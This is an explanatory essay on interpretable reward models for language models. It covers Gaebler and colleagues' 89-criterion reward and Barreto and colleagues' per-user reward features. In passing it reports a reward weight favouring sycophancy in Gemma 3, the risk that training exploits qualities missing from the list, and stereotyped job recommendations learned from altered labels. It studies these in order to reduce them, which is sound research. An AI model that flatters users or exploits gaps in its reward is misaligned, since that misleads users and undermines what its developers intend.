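Gaebler and colleagues did this with three models. The estimated weight on sycophancy, which the constitution discourages, was positive for Gemma 3, near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Their measure of sycophancy compares a response with a new response to the same prompt after the user's opinion is removed, so warm praise alone doesn't count. The positive weight is still uncertain evidence that Gemma 3 preferred sycophantic responses, because the researchers estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and when criteria overlap, the sign of one weight can depend on the others.

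Developers can see such a weight and change it, whatever its cause. The researchers had users say that they liked or disliked a poem or a mathematical solution, and measured how much this changed the model's rating of it. Training with a penalty on sycophancy reduced this effect in all three models. It also reduced the effect for arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. They also tried an infinite penalty, which turns the reward into a lexicographic rule that puts avoiding sycophancy first.

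Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviors could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. They exempted two criteria for liberal and conservative arguments, which the constitution treats as neither good nor bad in themselves. The constraint rules out any reward for sycophancy, while the rankings still determine how much each criterion matters. Models trained with the constraint behaved much like those trained without it, so it is mainly useful as a safeguard.

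Some criteria are easier to adjust separately than others. Changing the weights on political arguments left harmfulness fairly stable, but increasing the weights on helpfulness made responses more helpful and more harmful.

The method doesn't require either kind of sparsity. All 89 criteria can have nonzero weights, and those that don't apply to a prompt need not affect the choice. But the method assumes that each criterion has the same weight for every prompt.

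### What a fixed list leaves out

A written list of qualities can still lose considerations, because training can sacrifice any quality missing from it. Gaebler and colleagues tried to prevent this by including qualities they had no plans to adjust, such as accuracy and clarity, and by revising the list several times to fill gaps. They concede that training may still exploit whatever the list omits.

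Their own selection of 89 criteria illustrates the difficulty. They kept the criteria they wanted to adjust, and kept others only if their scores varied among the candidate responses at least as much as a yes-or-no criterion that applies to one response in ten. This test could exclude a criterion for a rare but serious fault, and the fault could then become common during training. Their experiments would probably not have revealed this, because they trained the models to imitate the best of a fixed set of candidates. Reinforcement learning gives a model more freedom to find responses that exploit a missing criterion.

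Leaving a consideration out of the criteria can also be useful. In another experiment, a model recommended one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name, and the researchers changed a growing share of the preference labels to favor gender stereotypes. As the share grew, models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, while those trained with the criteria changed little. The criteria include a penalty for treating men and women differently, but none of them records which sex benefits, so the reward cannot directly learn the stereotype. The comparison somewhat favors the criteria, because the ordinary reward models received twice as many of the altered hiring labels, and the criterion weights were also fit to unaltered rankings from other tasks.

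The same restriction would also exclude legitimate concerns that nobody had written down. Developers could look for these by collecting ordinary human comparisons as well. If raters repeatedly prefer responses that score lower on the written criteria, their reasons may point to a missing criterion.

### Personal weights over shared features

A reward model that uses the same weights for everyone can also lose considerations that matter to only some people. Suppose 51 percent of users firmly prefer one answer and 49 percent firmly prefer another. Such a model can satisfy at most 51 percent of them, while one that accurately predicts each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

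Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn a set of features that all users share and a separate list of weights for each person h:

r_h(response) = w_h1 φ₁ + w_h2 φ₂ + … + w_hd φ_d.

Each φ is a feature the model calculates from the prompt and response, and each w is the weight person h gives that feature. Training learns both from comparisons labeled by rater. For a new user, the method freezes the features and estimates only the d weights, using ordinary logistic regression on that person's choices. Nobody has to name the features or explain a choice.

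The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, which does not identify raters. In one set of experiments, they created artificial raters from features supplied with the dataset. The method either clearly outperformed the alternatives or matched them with a simpler design, depending on how much the raters disagreed. Some of the alternatives also adapted to the user.

Results with real people suggest smaller gains, since personal information barely improved Chen and colleagues' predictions in PRISM. Barreto and colleagues' features might capture differences that the text measures in that study missed, but more features tend to require more answers from each user. If each person cares about only a few features, an l1 penalty on the personal weights could reduce the number of answers needed.

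The method assumes something close to dataset-level sparsity, because one fairly short list of features has to work for everyone. It is more flexible than a single reward because each person can weight the features differently. A feature can also depend on the prompt, representing rhyme in a poem and cooking time in a recipe, so people don't have to use the same cues for every request. But the list is learned from the raters in the training data. If none of them cared whether a medical answer suited someone who is pregnant, the list may have no feature for it, and then a new user who does care couldn't express that with any choice of weights.
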